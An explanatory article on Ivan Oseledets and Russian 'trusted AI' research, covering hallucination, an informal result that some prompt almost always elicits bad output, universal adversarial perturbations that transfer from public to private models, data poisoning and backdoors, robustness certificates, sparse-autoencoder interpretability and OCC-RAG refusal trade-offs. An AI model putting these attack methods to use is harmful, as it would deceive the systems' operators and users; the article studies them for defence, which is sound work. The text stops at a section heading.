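# Ivan Oseledets on trustworthy AI, reliability and the risks of AI systems

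## Oseledets and the Russian idea of trusted AI

Ivan Oseledets is a Russian mathematician who heads the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. In *Математика и ИИ* ("Mathematics and AI"), the slides of a 2023 lecture, he writes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, still lack a theory that would explain how they behave. He marks this as his own view and says the models need "a certain axiomatics", a set of basic assumptions from which their odd properties would follow. He also writes that neural networks need more stable designs for work that demands precision.

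The second point is that a proof that a good network exists does not guarantee that an engineer will get one. In 2017 the mathematician Dmitry Yarotsky showed that a deep network of a standard kind can approximate the function y = x² with an error that falls exponentially as the number of parameters grows. Similar results hold for much wider classes of function. According to Oseledets, networks never achieve this in practice because the usual training methods do not find the parameter values that the theorem shows to exist. He attributes this to composition. A deep network is a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one before, and such a chain is ill-conditioned, meaning that a slight change in its parameters can change the result a great deal. The remaining error is tolerable when sorting images into classes, but not when computing a smooth function.

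Oseledets became known for his work on tensor decompositions, which represent a huge many-dimensional table of numbers using small ones so that a computer can store it and calculate with it. He has published more than 200 articles and has a team of over 200 scientists at AIRI, according to Startup Village's conference biography, *Ivan Oseledets*, which also lists him as dean of the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence at Moscow State University. He is also a full professor at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, where he runs the Laboratory of Computational Intelligence, according to Skoltech's *Ivan Oseledets*. AIRI describes its mission as creating "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems". Its newest model is a small one for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps and can use tools. The model is part of a project that Sberbank,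 Russia's largest bank, supports, according to CNews's *AIRI представил экономичную текстовую модель для агентных задач* (2026).

### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, and Oseledets defines a language model by that product:

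p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xₙ is the nth token and the vertical bar means "given". Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters until the probabilities fit what people wrote.

No factor in the product measures whether a statement is true. After the words "The capital of Australia is", both "Canberra" and "Sydney" are plausible continuations, and their probabilities depend on the training texts. Models invent references in the same way. A common surname, a recent year and a title in the right vocabulary are each likely after the words before them, even if no such article exists. A fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources is usually called a hallucination. Rumyantseva (2026), in *Аналитик Котилевец*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT, treats such inventions as a basic feature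 of how language models work rather than a random fault. Brodsky, in *Can we trust the machines?*, cites a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union in which nearly half of the answers from major AI assistants misrepresented facts or fabricated citations, though its rate may not apply to current models. Developers can lower the rate with further training or by giving the model a text to answer from, but the formula does not guarantee that an answer is true.

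In his lecture, Oseledets presented an informal theoretical result on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. If a model has some chance, however small, of producing a "bad" text, then there is a prompt t that makes it produce one almost every time. Formally, p(B(y) = 1) ≈ 1 for y drawn from p(· | t), where B(y) equals 1 if the text y is bad. One can also estimate how long the prompt must be. The slide omits the conditions under which the result holds. If they are met, making bad output rare does not protect against a person who is free to write the prompt, and an average error rate measured on ordinary questions will not reveal the problem.

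### What "trusted" means

Russian engineers and officials discuss these worries using the term доверенный ИИ ("trusted AI"), which means AI whose security and reliability developers have assured through testing and controlled development. The word "trusted" was already used in computing. Namiot, Ilyushin and Pilipenko explain in *On Trusted AI Platforms* that a trusted computing system runs only certain applications and guards them against interference. Trusting such a system means being confident that the applications work as they did in testing. That confidence is not enough for machine learning, because an application can run as intended, without interference, and still give unreliable results when the data change. For example, a model that reads X-rays from one make of scanner may fail on another even if its software has no bugs.

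Trusted AI had no official definition when Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in the presidential decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019). None of the twelve entries in the strategy's glossary defines it. The strategy later attributes the low level of trust in the technology partly to people not understanding how neural networks reach their results.

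Decree No. 124 of February 2024 amended the strategy and added the missing definition. Arutyun Avetisyan, director of the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), quotes it in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (2025). It defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet standards of безопасность (safety and security), are developed with regard to objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and in use exclude harm to people, violations of their basic rights and freedoms, and damage to the interests of society and the state.

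The Russian noun in that definition, безопасность, means both "safety" and "security". In a talk about software in general, *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем* (January 2025), Avetisyan added a footnote equating trustedness with безопасность. In the talk on AI, twelve days later, he called cybersecurity only a part of trustedness. The two statements are consistent only if безопасность covers more than cybersecurity.

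European officials use the word "trustworthy", which has a broader meaning. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI said that trustworthy systems should be lawful, ethical and robust, and its requirements also covered privacy, human oversight and the environment. The EU's AI Act turned the technical part of this into a requirement that high-risk systems have "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", a clause that Tyukin (2025) quotes in *О границах верифицируемой устойчивости и надежности Искусственного Интеллекта, построенного на эмпирических данных*. Russian speakers do not always distinguish the two words. Padaryan (2025), in *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ*, listed the American executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI under the heading доверенный ИИ, as part of a world trend.

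As written, the 2024 Russian definition is close to the European one, since both cover ethics and discrimination, but it adds the interests of the state. Its wording is also stricter, because a trusted technology must exclude harm, while the European clause requires a level of robustness that suits the use. Testing cannot show that harm is impossible, so anyone applying the Russian definition must replace that requirement with something measurable. The obvious candidates are engineering measures: bugs found and fixed, attacks tried, and error rates on a known set of cases.

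### The programme of 2022

That engineering approach is the subject of "Trusted Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Promising Solutions", a short paper in Doklady Mathematics with Oseledets among its twenty authors. He is listed fifteenth in the Russian original, Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), *Доверенный искусственный интеллект*, where the names are roughly alphabetical after the first two, although AIRI's catalogue entry, Oseledets, Khachay and colleagues (2023), *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, puts him first. The catalogue dates the paper 21 March 2023, but the journal received the manuscript on 28 October 2022 and accepted it four days later, according to the bibliographic record for Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), *Trusted artificial intelligence*. Half of the authors worked at ISP RAS, which had set up a Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence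 in 2021 under a federal project. The paper is that centre's plan of work and progress report, and its claims are those of the group as a whole.

Turdakov and colleagues argue that existing tools for secure software development cannot deal effectively with the threats that AI brings. Those tools look for defects in code, either by checking a program's source for errors (static analysis) or by running the program on malformed input to make it fail (fuzzing). A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, and the rule it learns can be fragile even when all the code is correct. Turdakov and colleagues do not expect official standards alone to close the gap, because a standard has little effect until someone builds the tools to implement it.

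They begin with a threat that the old tools can handle. Developers build neural networks on frameworks, shared code libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and a flaw in a framework can let an attacker into every system that uses it. The centre's staff singled out the component that loads finished models, because developers often get these models from untrusted sources. Fuzzing found seven errors in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow, while static analysis found thirteen in PyTorch and eight in TensorFlow. The staff reported the errors to the frameworks' developers, collected the fixes in "trusted versions" of PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2, and gave these to industrial partners to try. Since both frameworks keep changing, the centre also built a system to check new code as it arrives.

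In an adversarial attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input, such as adding noise too faint to see in a picture, that changes the model's answer. Staff at the centre successfully attacked a system that marks out regions in X-ray images and models that predict a person's age from gene expression. These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the inside of the model.

One remedy is to smooth the model so that small changes to the input matter less. This can yield a robustness certificate, a mathematical bound on how far, or how often, the output can change. The example in the paper comes from Skoltech, and Oseledets is one of its inventors: a bound on the probability that a model fails when the attack comes from a given distribution of changes. (A real attacker need not keep to the distribution.)

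The other remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own training data and have the model learn from the damaged examples. Some of the authors worked on a more abstract version, in which the attacker slightly falsifies the values that an optimisation method receives. They proved that their method tolerates as much falsification as any method can, without needing extra evaluations. The result is strong, but it covers only convex problems, roughly those with a single valley to descend into, and training a deep network is not a convex problem.

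The authors also list backdoors, hidden behaviours that somebody plants in a model and can later trigger, but report no results on them. They argue that an attacker can exploit a poor understanding of what drives a neural network's output, for example by poisoning its training data, and that networks should therefore be made easier to interpret. One method shows the training examples that the network treats as closest to a given case. Another builds a decision tree that imitates the network and marks regions where its output should not be trusted. They tested the methods on a network that sorted points described by two numbers into two classes. They thought the methods could apply to fully connected networks of any size, a category that does not include the designs behind language models.

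Two methods for catching a text model's mistakes are closer to the problem of hallucination. The first masks different weights in the last layer to create an ensemble of networks, then combines their estimates to judge how confidently a text can be assigned to its class. The second measures how far a new text is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. In experiments on classifying texts and identifying names, the two methods detected errors considerably more reliably than others that need more computation.

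The authors' most useful point may be that trust and performance should be tested together. Without a minimum for accuracy and speed, it is trivial to build a model that withstands every adversarial attack, such as a program that gives the same diagnosis for every X-ray. The authors had assembled benchmarks for text, images, video, graphs and tables and had drawn up criteria of trust, but they had yet to run trials on real systems or build a cloud platform for all the tools. The main practical result of 2022 was the "trusted" frameworks, which came out of fuzzing and static analysis, methods that the authors consider insufficient.

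### From research to standards

The journal received the manuscript about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text models it discusses sort documents and extract facts, and none answers a user's questions at length. The paper also does not discuss agents. Its list of threats therefore leaves out models that invent sources or use tools to take harmful actions.

The centre has since moved into applications and rule-making. Avetisyan described its joint projects in medicine and the humanities in *Artificial intelligence in the humanitarian field. Threats and opportunities*, which expanded on a March 2024 report to the Academy's general assembly. In *Trusted artificial intelligence*, also from 2024, Avetisyan wrote that efforts to set standards for trusted AI had not yet succeeded. By May 2025 ISP RAS was leading a working group on secure AI development whose members included the digital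 ministry, the bank VTB and several security companies. Vartan Padaryan, the group's chairman, argued in slides for a forum that month that regulation alone cannot secure trust and that developers need tools. Andrei Chechulin of the Academy's St Petersburg research centre proposed a register of trusted AI technologies in *От угроз к доверию* in 2025.

A draft standard for the secure development of AI software followed, which Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov presented in May 2026 in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ*. They observed that people were already ignoring proposed AI rules that came without clear criteria or any means of checking compliance. The 2022 paper, on which Turdakov was the lead author, made much the same complaint.

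The law on large AI models that Putin signed in July 2026 creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national", and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) mentions no "trusted" category. Both categories require data to be processed in Russia with the participation of Russian companies, which does not affect whether a model's answers are correct. The software executive Oleg Sazhin explained in CNews' *Какие модели ИИ получат статус суверенных в России* (2026) that the detailed criteria take effect on 1 March 2027, and that systems that exist by then are exempt from the restrictions until September 2032 if they keep and process their data in Russia.

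## Research on robustness and on explaining neural networks

In 2023, Oseledets called deep networks ill-conditioned, referring to their parameters. He had already studied a similar weakness in how they respond to inputs. He and Valentin Khrulkov, a colleague at Skoltech, looked for the small change to a picture that disturbs a network most, and found that a single change can disturb it on many pictures.

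### One change for many images

An image classifier turns a list of pixel values into new lists of numbers, layer by layer, until the last list gives a probability for each class. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, picked one of the middle layers and studied how its output f(x) responds when the image x changes slightly. The Jacobian matrix J describes this response. It is a table of sensitivities, with a row for each number in the layer's output and a column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that pixel. For a small change v,

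f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ Jv

The attacker therefore wants an invisible change v that makes Jv as large as possible. Khrulkov and Oseledets let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. They measured the size of Jv in a way that depends mostly on its largest entries.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a layer has two outputs, and the rows of J are (2, −1) and (1, −3). Each pixel may change by at most 0.1. Brightening both pixels, v = (0.1, 0.1), gives Jv = (0.1, −0.2). Brightening the first and darkening the second, v = (0.1, −0.1), gives Jv = (0.3, 0.4). Each pixel changes by 0.1 in both cases, but the largest effect on the layer is twice as big in the second. For another image, the rows of J are (1, −2) and (2, −1). The change (0.1, −0.1) again has the larger effect, giving (0.3, 0.3) rather than (−0.1, 0.1).

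To find a change that works on many images, Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the tables for 64 images into one and maximised the total effect. The full table would have taken about 30 terabytes to store, but they never wrote it out, because their algorithm only needs to multiply it by vectors, which ordinary deep-learning software can do directly. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary vector v, multiplies it by the table and then by the table's transpose, rescales the result and repeats until v settles.

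They then added the pattern to 50,000 images, which did not need to resemble the 64 used to make it. The VGG-19 network changed its predicted label for 60% of the images, VGG-16 for 52% and ResNet50 for 44%. These "fooling rates" count all changed labels, including those for images the network had already got wrong. A pattern made from 16 images reached 56% on VGG-19, while an earlier method had needed about 3,000 images for similar rates.

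Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that one pattern works on so many images because the first layers of a network detect edges whatever the picture shows, so they are sensitive to similar changes from one image to the next. The best patterns came from layers near the input and looked like edges. Patterns also worked on networks other than the one used to make them, sometimes better than patterns made using the target network. An attacker can therefore prepare a pattern on a public model and use it against a private one.

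Khrulkov and Oseledets hoped that the maximum of Jv could also measure a network's robustness. It roughly matched the fooling rates across the three networks, but not across the layers of a single network. In VGG-19, the best attack came from a layer with a maximum of 785, while a layer with a maximum of 3,064 gave a weaker attack. They proposed training networks to keep their Jacobians small, but left the experiment for later. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on the method and describes universal attacks as still relatively rare.

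### A certificate for random changes

Researchers want robustness certificates because a network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021), on which Oseledets is the last of six authors, presents a probabilistic certificate, the kind that the 2022 programme for trusted AI later promoted. It works on any classifier without modifying it, whereas smoothing methods certify a slower version of the model that averages its answers over many altered inputs.

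The method begins with the gap between the two most probable classes. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2. Half the gap is d = 0.25. If an alteration to the image moves every class probability by less than 0.25, "cat" stays above 0.45 and everything else stays below it, so the label cannot change. Let Z be the largest movement in any class probability when the image undergoes a random alteration. The probability of a changed label is then at most the probability that Z reaches d, and the Chernoff bound limits that: for any positive number t,

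P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

where E means the average over all random alterations. If Z were always 0.05, for instance, t = 20 would give e¹/e⁵, or about 0.018. The user may pick whichever t gives the lowest bound.

The true average is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it. They draw 200 random versions of the image, compute the bound, repeat this 30 times, and divide the largest result by 0.9 as a safety margin. The versions are rotated, shifted, or changed in brightness, contrast or scale within fixed limits, such as 10 degrees of rotation either way for small colour photographs. The resulting guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that an alteration drawn at random from this range changes the label.

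The guarantee depends on an assumption about the spread of e^(tZ). If its standard deviation is about equal to its mean, their theorem puts the chance of an underestimate below one in 200 trillion. But the procedure checks only 6,000 versions of an image, so it would miss a failure that occurs in one version out of 10,000 about 55% of the time. With a failure that rare, the spread is far larger than the theorem allows.

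Even a perfectly accurate bound would be of little use in judging how well a classifier withstands an attacker. For example, a classifier might misread an image only when the image is rotated by between 7.30 and 7.31 degrees. A certificate that 99.95% of rotations up to 10 degrees either way are harmless would be correct, but an attacker who knows the weak spot could rotate the image by 7.305 degrees and succeed every time. The difference between random and deliberate changes is even greater for noise, because an image has many thousands of pixel values and random noise will almost never resemble the one pattern that Khrulkov and Oseledets's algorithm finds. The certificate suits cases such as a camera that somebody may mount slightly crooked, because nobody is choosing the angle to cause an error.

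Researchers accept guarantees that hold only with high probability because they take less computation and cover larger changes to the input. The method in *PROVEN* (2018) could certify changes up to about 75% larger than a worst-case method could, when its guarantee had to hold with 99.99% confidence rather than for every possible change.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Worst-case certificates cover deliberate attacks within a stated range of inputs, but they are hard to compute for large networks. The technique that needs the least computation, interval arithmetic, passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how the ranges become too wide. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ =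 x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. The true sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. The method doesn't account for the dependence of y₁ and y₂ on the same inputs, and over many layers such errors accumulate until the bound is useless.

Better methods keep track of these dependencies, and complete methods split the problem into cases until they reach a definite answer. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with network size. Memory is also a limit because standard tools must fit all their tables on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin of Moscow State University spread the network's weights over two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

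The field's annual competition gives a fair picture of what is feasible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Researchers at Stony Brook University had built the second-placed tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, was VGG-16, one of the networks that Khrulkov and Oseledets had attacked nine years earlier. The benchmark for classifying sentences used a network with about 4,000 parameters. A small language model with eight billion parameters has two million times as many.

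For language models, researchers therefore use smoothing instead, which only requires running the model many times. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make many copies of a text, replace a random selection of words in each with synonyms, and discard copies whose meaning has drifted. They then run the model on the remaining copies and take the most common label. If that label's lead is large enough, then with high statistical confidence, no change to a limited number of words will alter it.

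The limit is tight. The basic reasoning is that an attacker who changes some words can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them. If a text has 20 words and each copy keeps 4, one changed word appears in 20% of the copies, so with two possible labels the winning label needs more than 70% of the vote to be safe. Two changed words require about 87%, and three would require more than 100%, so no certificate is possible for three. Wang and colleagues include a correction factor that can relax these conditions, but they also shorten the text to its most important words first, and the certificate applies to the shortened text.

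All of this concerns models that pick one label from a list, and a stable label may still be wrong. Certificates for models that handle both images and text cover less. Those in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) apply to changes to the image but not to the text of the prompt. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying free text generation and instruction following "remains challenging". So nobody can yet certify a chatbot's answers the way one can certify an image classifier's label. A guarantee that covers a limited number of changed words would also not help against the attacker in Oseledets's 2023 lecture, because that attacker writes the whole prompt.

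### Looking for readable features

If nobody can prove that a language model will behave, one alternative is to look inside it. While the model processes a token, each layer holds a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore assume that the list is a sum of directions, each of which stands for one concept, and that only a few are active at a time:

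x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns the directions d and their strengths z. It is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping almost every z at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after the texts that activate it. Other researchers proposed the assumption behind the method, but it is the kind Oseledets asked for in his lecture.

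Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used the method to look for reasoning in a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on one of the model's layers. Oseledets is the last of the paper's seven authors, who released a first version in March 2025.

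They first compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", that are much more common in the chains of thought and seem to mark moments of reasoning. Their measure, ReasonScore, is high for a feature that is active mostly around these words, and around many of them rather than just one. They took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the texts that activated each, and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

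Then they amplified features one at a time while the model solved problems. Of the 46 features, nine raised its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by at least half a percentage point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They tested the best nine more widely, along with one that shortened the model's reasoning. The most successful feature raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems out of 30. Several others gained one problem. On the 500 problems, which they had also used to pick the features, the best result was an increase from 93.2% to 95.4%. Another feature made the model's chains of thought on those problems 20.5% longer.

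Galichin and colleagues last tested where the features come from. None of the 46 appeared in an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, and only 4% appeared with the base model and reasoning texts. With the reasoning model and reasoning texts, 51–60% appeared, depending on the order of training. They conclude that the features arise when developers train a model to reason. The result fits that conclusion, but the features could also track a style of writing that the model learned in the same training.

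Five of the seven authors, including Oseledets, then helped write *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which casts doubt on this kind of evidence. It shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well from the wrong features. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions and added about 20 at a time to produce each artificial "activation". The data therefore satisfied the method's central assumption, and they gave each autoencoder the right number of features and the right level of sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four leading designs all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. The directions they found were mainly the most common ones.

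For real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control. They trained autoencoders in which they held some part at random values or close to them. If the usual tests detect real features, these crippled versions should do much worse than normal ones. They did not:

| Test | Normal training | Random or near-random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
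| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version of the control that did best overall was only partly random. Each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left room for learning. With directions completely fixed, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm" but a criticism of how researchers evaluate them.

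They did not retest the 46 reasoning features, and they worked with other models. Still, their control undermines the kind of evidence on which much of the case for those features rested. The earlier autoencoder reconstructed 84.2% of the variation, but this is now weak evidence, and readable examples are less convincing when near-random directions also produce them. The amplification results are more convincing because they concern what the model does, although the editing test suggests that random directions should also be amplified for comparison.

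Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), working outside AIRI, ran a more direct test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* The autoencoders they examined included Galichin and colleagues' own. They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few words that strongly activate each feature into texts with no reasoning in them. This raised the activity of 77 of the 100 features when the reasoning texts were mathematical, and 59 when they were general. From the features that did not respond, they took 40 cases and had another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, write counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that does not. None of the 40 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

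Ma and colleagues did not select features by ReasonScore, so they may not have tested any of the 46. Their definition is also strict, since a single feature must track reasoning under any wording. But ReasonScore is more exposed to their objection than most measures because it starts from a list of words. A feature that stands for "wait" would score well, and amplifying it could make the model write "wait" more often, carry on for longer and sometimes catch a mistake. Galichin and colleagues have shown that certain features change how long the model deliberates and may improve its answers a little, but not that these features are its reasoning. A safety check that relied on reading them would therefore be premature.

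### The SAIL laboratory

Oleg Rogov, a co-author of both AIRI papers on autoencoders, has taught in Oseledets's group at Skoltech since 2019. According to Startup Village's *Oleg Rogov*, he became head of SAIL in March 2025, a secure AI laboratory that AIRI set up with MTUCI, a Moscow technical university for communications. Rogov's group works on defending neural networks against attacks, preventing the theft of models and data, detecting fakes, and watermarking.

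AIRI has also found a protective use for universal perturbations. In June 2025, the Russian news site www1.ru reported that the institute had developed "universal patches" for sound files, which hide the biometric traits of a speaker's voice without changing the words or their meaning.

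## Hallucinations and the checking of answers

Public remarks by Oseledets on hallucinations are hard to find. The most relevant passage is in an October 2026 interview with the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, *Иван Оселедец: Наука должна оставаться международной*, though the word "hallucination" does not appear in it. When the interviewer asked for measurable results from Russian work on efficient neural networks, Oseledets cited OCC-RAG, a pair of small language models that answer questions from a supplied text, and CADENA, which turns a scan of a machine part into an editable computer model.

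Oseledets was talking about efficiency, but both systems are also relevant to preventing wrong answers. OCC-RAG is meant to refuse to answer when the text lacks the information, and CADENA compares its work with the scanned shape as it works. He told Vedomosti that the OCC-RAG models can combine several facts and reason in steps, and that they match models two to six times their size on such tasks. He also said they beat Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on the ConFiQA test, but cautioned, "Of course, this is a comparison in certain tasks and on specific tests."

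### How OCC-RAG learns to answer from a text

In grounded answering, a model has to answer a question using only the passages it is given. Usually a search program finds the passages first, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OCC-RAG only does the answering and has no search program of its own.

*OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Oseledets is the last of the ten authors and the corresponding author. The team made the models by further training two small Qwen3 models on 3.25 million question-answer pairs. On eight graphics processors, this took 17 hours for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. When Oseledets said that the models had beaten Qwen, he was therefore comparing them with the model family they were built from.

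Most of the training questions, 2.78 million, need only one fact. A larger language model wrote ten short questions about each Wikipedia paragraph, and the team added similar paragraphs from linked pages as distractions. Questions that combine facts are harder to produce, because a model can write a good question and then get the answer wrong. For these, the team turned the passages into a graph of facts, picked a path through it, and had the model write a question that can be answered only by following that path. The answer is the end of the path, so the model doesn't have to supply it.

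One of their examples asks which unit the main character of the series featuring Karen Hayes belongs to. The first passage identifies Hayes as a character in the television series *24*. Another, about a character in *Law & Order*, is irrelevant. The last describes Jack Bauer as the lead character of *24* and a member of the Counter Terrorist Unit. The model has to work out what the question needs, list what each passage contributes, and join the facts. It then has to label the question answerable or unanswerable before it writes an answer. Savkin and colleagues put the label first so that training acts directly on the decision to refuse. They also discarded any worked example with more than ten words like "wait" and "alternatively". Galichin, who is also an author of this paper, had used such words to look for reasoning inside DeepSeek-R1.

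Only 43,000 of the training questions, about 1.3%, teach the model to refuse. To make them, the team removed some of the passages needed for an answer and gave the rest to a small reading program. If the program's answer no longer matched the original, they labelled the question unanswerable. This method takes few resources, but the program can also fail when the remaining text contains the answer, and these mistakes teach the model to refuse questions it should answer.

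The scores below are percentages. The Qwen3 models were allowed to reason at length before answering, which usually helps them.

| Model | ConFiQA | Questions combining several facts (MuSiQue) | Refusals when the answer is missing (MuSiQue-Un) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG, 0.6 billion | 79.9 | 36.6 | 86.9 |
| OCC-RAG, 1.7 billion | 81.4 | 38.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70.4 | 30.7 | 82.8 |
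| Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.1 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.3 | 45.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75.8 | 49.3 | 87.0 |

On ConFiQA, the two small models beat every other model in the comparison, including one with 32 billion parameters. Their refusal scores are close to those of much larger models. They are weaker at combining facts. On MuSiQue, which supplies ten passages per question, the better of the two gave the right answer only 38% of the time.

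Oseledets's caution is justified. The passages for the fact-combining questions came from the training portion of MuSiQue, so the models had been trained on material much like two of the tests. The Qwen models they beat were also not the newest, as Savkin and colleagues had already used Qwen3.5, from the next generation, to write the worked reasoning for their training data.

### Faithful answers and true ones

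ConFiQA measures only whether a model answers from the passage it is given, which is narrower than reliability in general. Each question comes with a deliberately false passage. The test's creators took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced one or more of the facts. A model scores a point if its answer contains the false fact from the passage, and nothing if it gives the true answer from memory.

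Savkin and colleagues illustrate this with a passage stating that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first president of the United States in 2022. Asked who the first US president is, OCC-RAG and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered "Charles de Gaulle", which Savkin and colleagues call faithful. A Llama model with eight billion parameters answered "George Washington", which they call truthful, and one with one billion answered "Donald Trump", which they call a hallucination. On ConFiQA, only "de Gaulle" would count as correct.

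They also report how often a model falls back on its memory. If P_o is the share of questions on which it gives the original, true answer and P_c the share on which it gives the one from the passage, the memorisation ratio is

M = P_o / (P_o + P_c)

The larger OCC-RAG model has an M of 5.0%, against 8.3% for the Qwen3 model of the same size. Since its P_c is 81.4%, its P_o is about 4%, and it gave neither answer on the remaining questions, roughly 14% of the total. Most of its remaining failures on this test therefore don't come from memory overriding the text, and further training against memorisation would do little to reduce them.

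Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text or the instructions. In the de Gaulle case the two standards conflict, so each of the first two answers is an error by one of them. Neither standard is right for every use. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants the contract's terms, even if they are unusual. A patient who asks about a dose from a leaflet with a misprint would be better served by a model that objected.

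OCC-RAG follows the document when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Other researchers have used the same test to study when a model should not do this. One of the prompts in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) warns the model that the document may be untrustworthy, and another tells it to reply "I don't know" if neither the document nor its own knowledge allows an accurate answer. This is harder than following the document, because the model must decide which of two conflicting sources is wrong, and a small model has less knowledge of its own to check the document against.

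### What refusing costs

A model that abstains makes fewer errors partly because it answers fewer questions. In an invented example, a company asks two models 1,000 questions about its own documents, which contain the answers to 800 of them. The first model always answers. It gets 680 of the 800 right and makes up answers to the other 200 questions. The second model refuses 174 of those 200 (87%), but it also refuses 80 questions that it could have answered.

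| Invented example | Always answers | Sometimes refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 746 |
| Right | 680 | 650 |
| Wrong | 320 | 96 |
| Refusals | 0 | 254 |

The second model makes 224 fewer errors but gives 30 fewer right answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, the second model is better when 650 − 96c is greater than 680 − 320c, or when c is above about 0.13. In most offices, the harm from acting on a wrong answer is far more than an eighth of the benefit of a right one, so the company should take the second model. A company that only wants ideas to follow up might prefer the first.

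The published results do not allow this calculation for OCC-RAG. Its refusal score covers only unanswerable questions, so a program that refused everything would get 100%. Savkin and colleagues do not report how often their models refuse answerable questions, so the 62% of ordinary MuSiQue questions without a right answer could be mostly errors or mostly refusals.

Newer tests report the missing figure. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gives the share of answerable questions that a model attempts, the share of unanswerable ones that it declines, and its accuracy on those it attempts. Most models became better at declining when given the results of a single search, but worse again when allowed to search repeatedly, although they attempted almost the same share of answerable questions. OCC-4B, the agent model that AIRI released in November 2026, comes from the same project as OCC-RAG and searches repeatedly,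 using what it finds at each step to refine the next query, according to CNews. The earlier models' good refusal scores may therefore not carry over to it. Developers have also used the project's synthetic data to train Sberbank's GigaChat 4 Ultra.

### CADENA and the measured part

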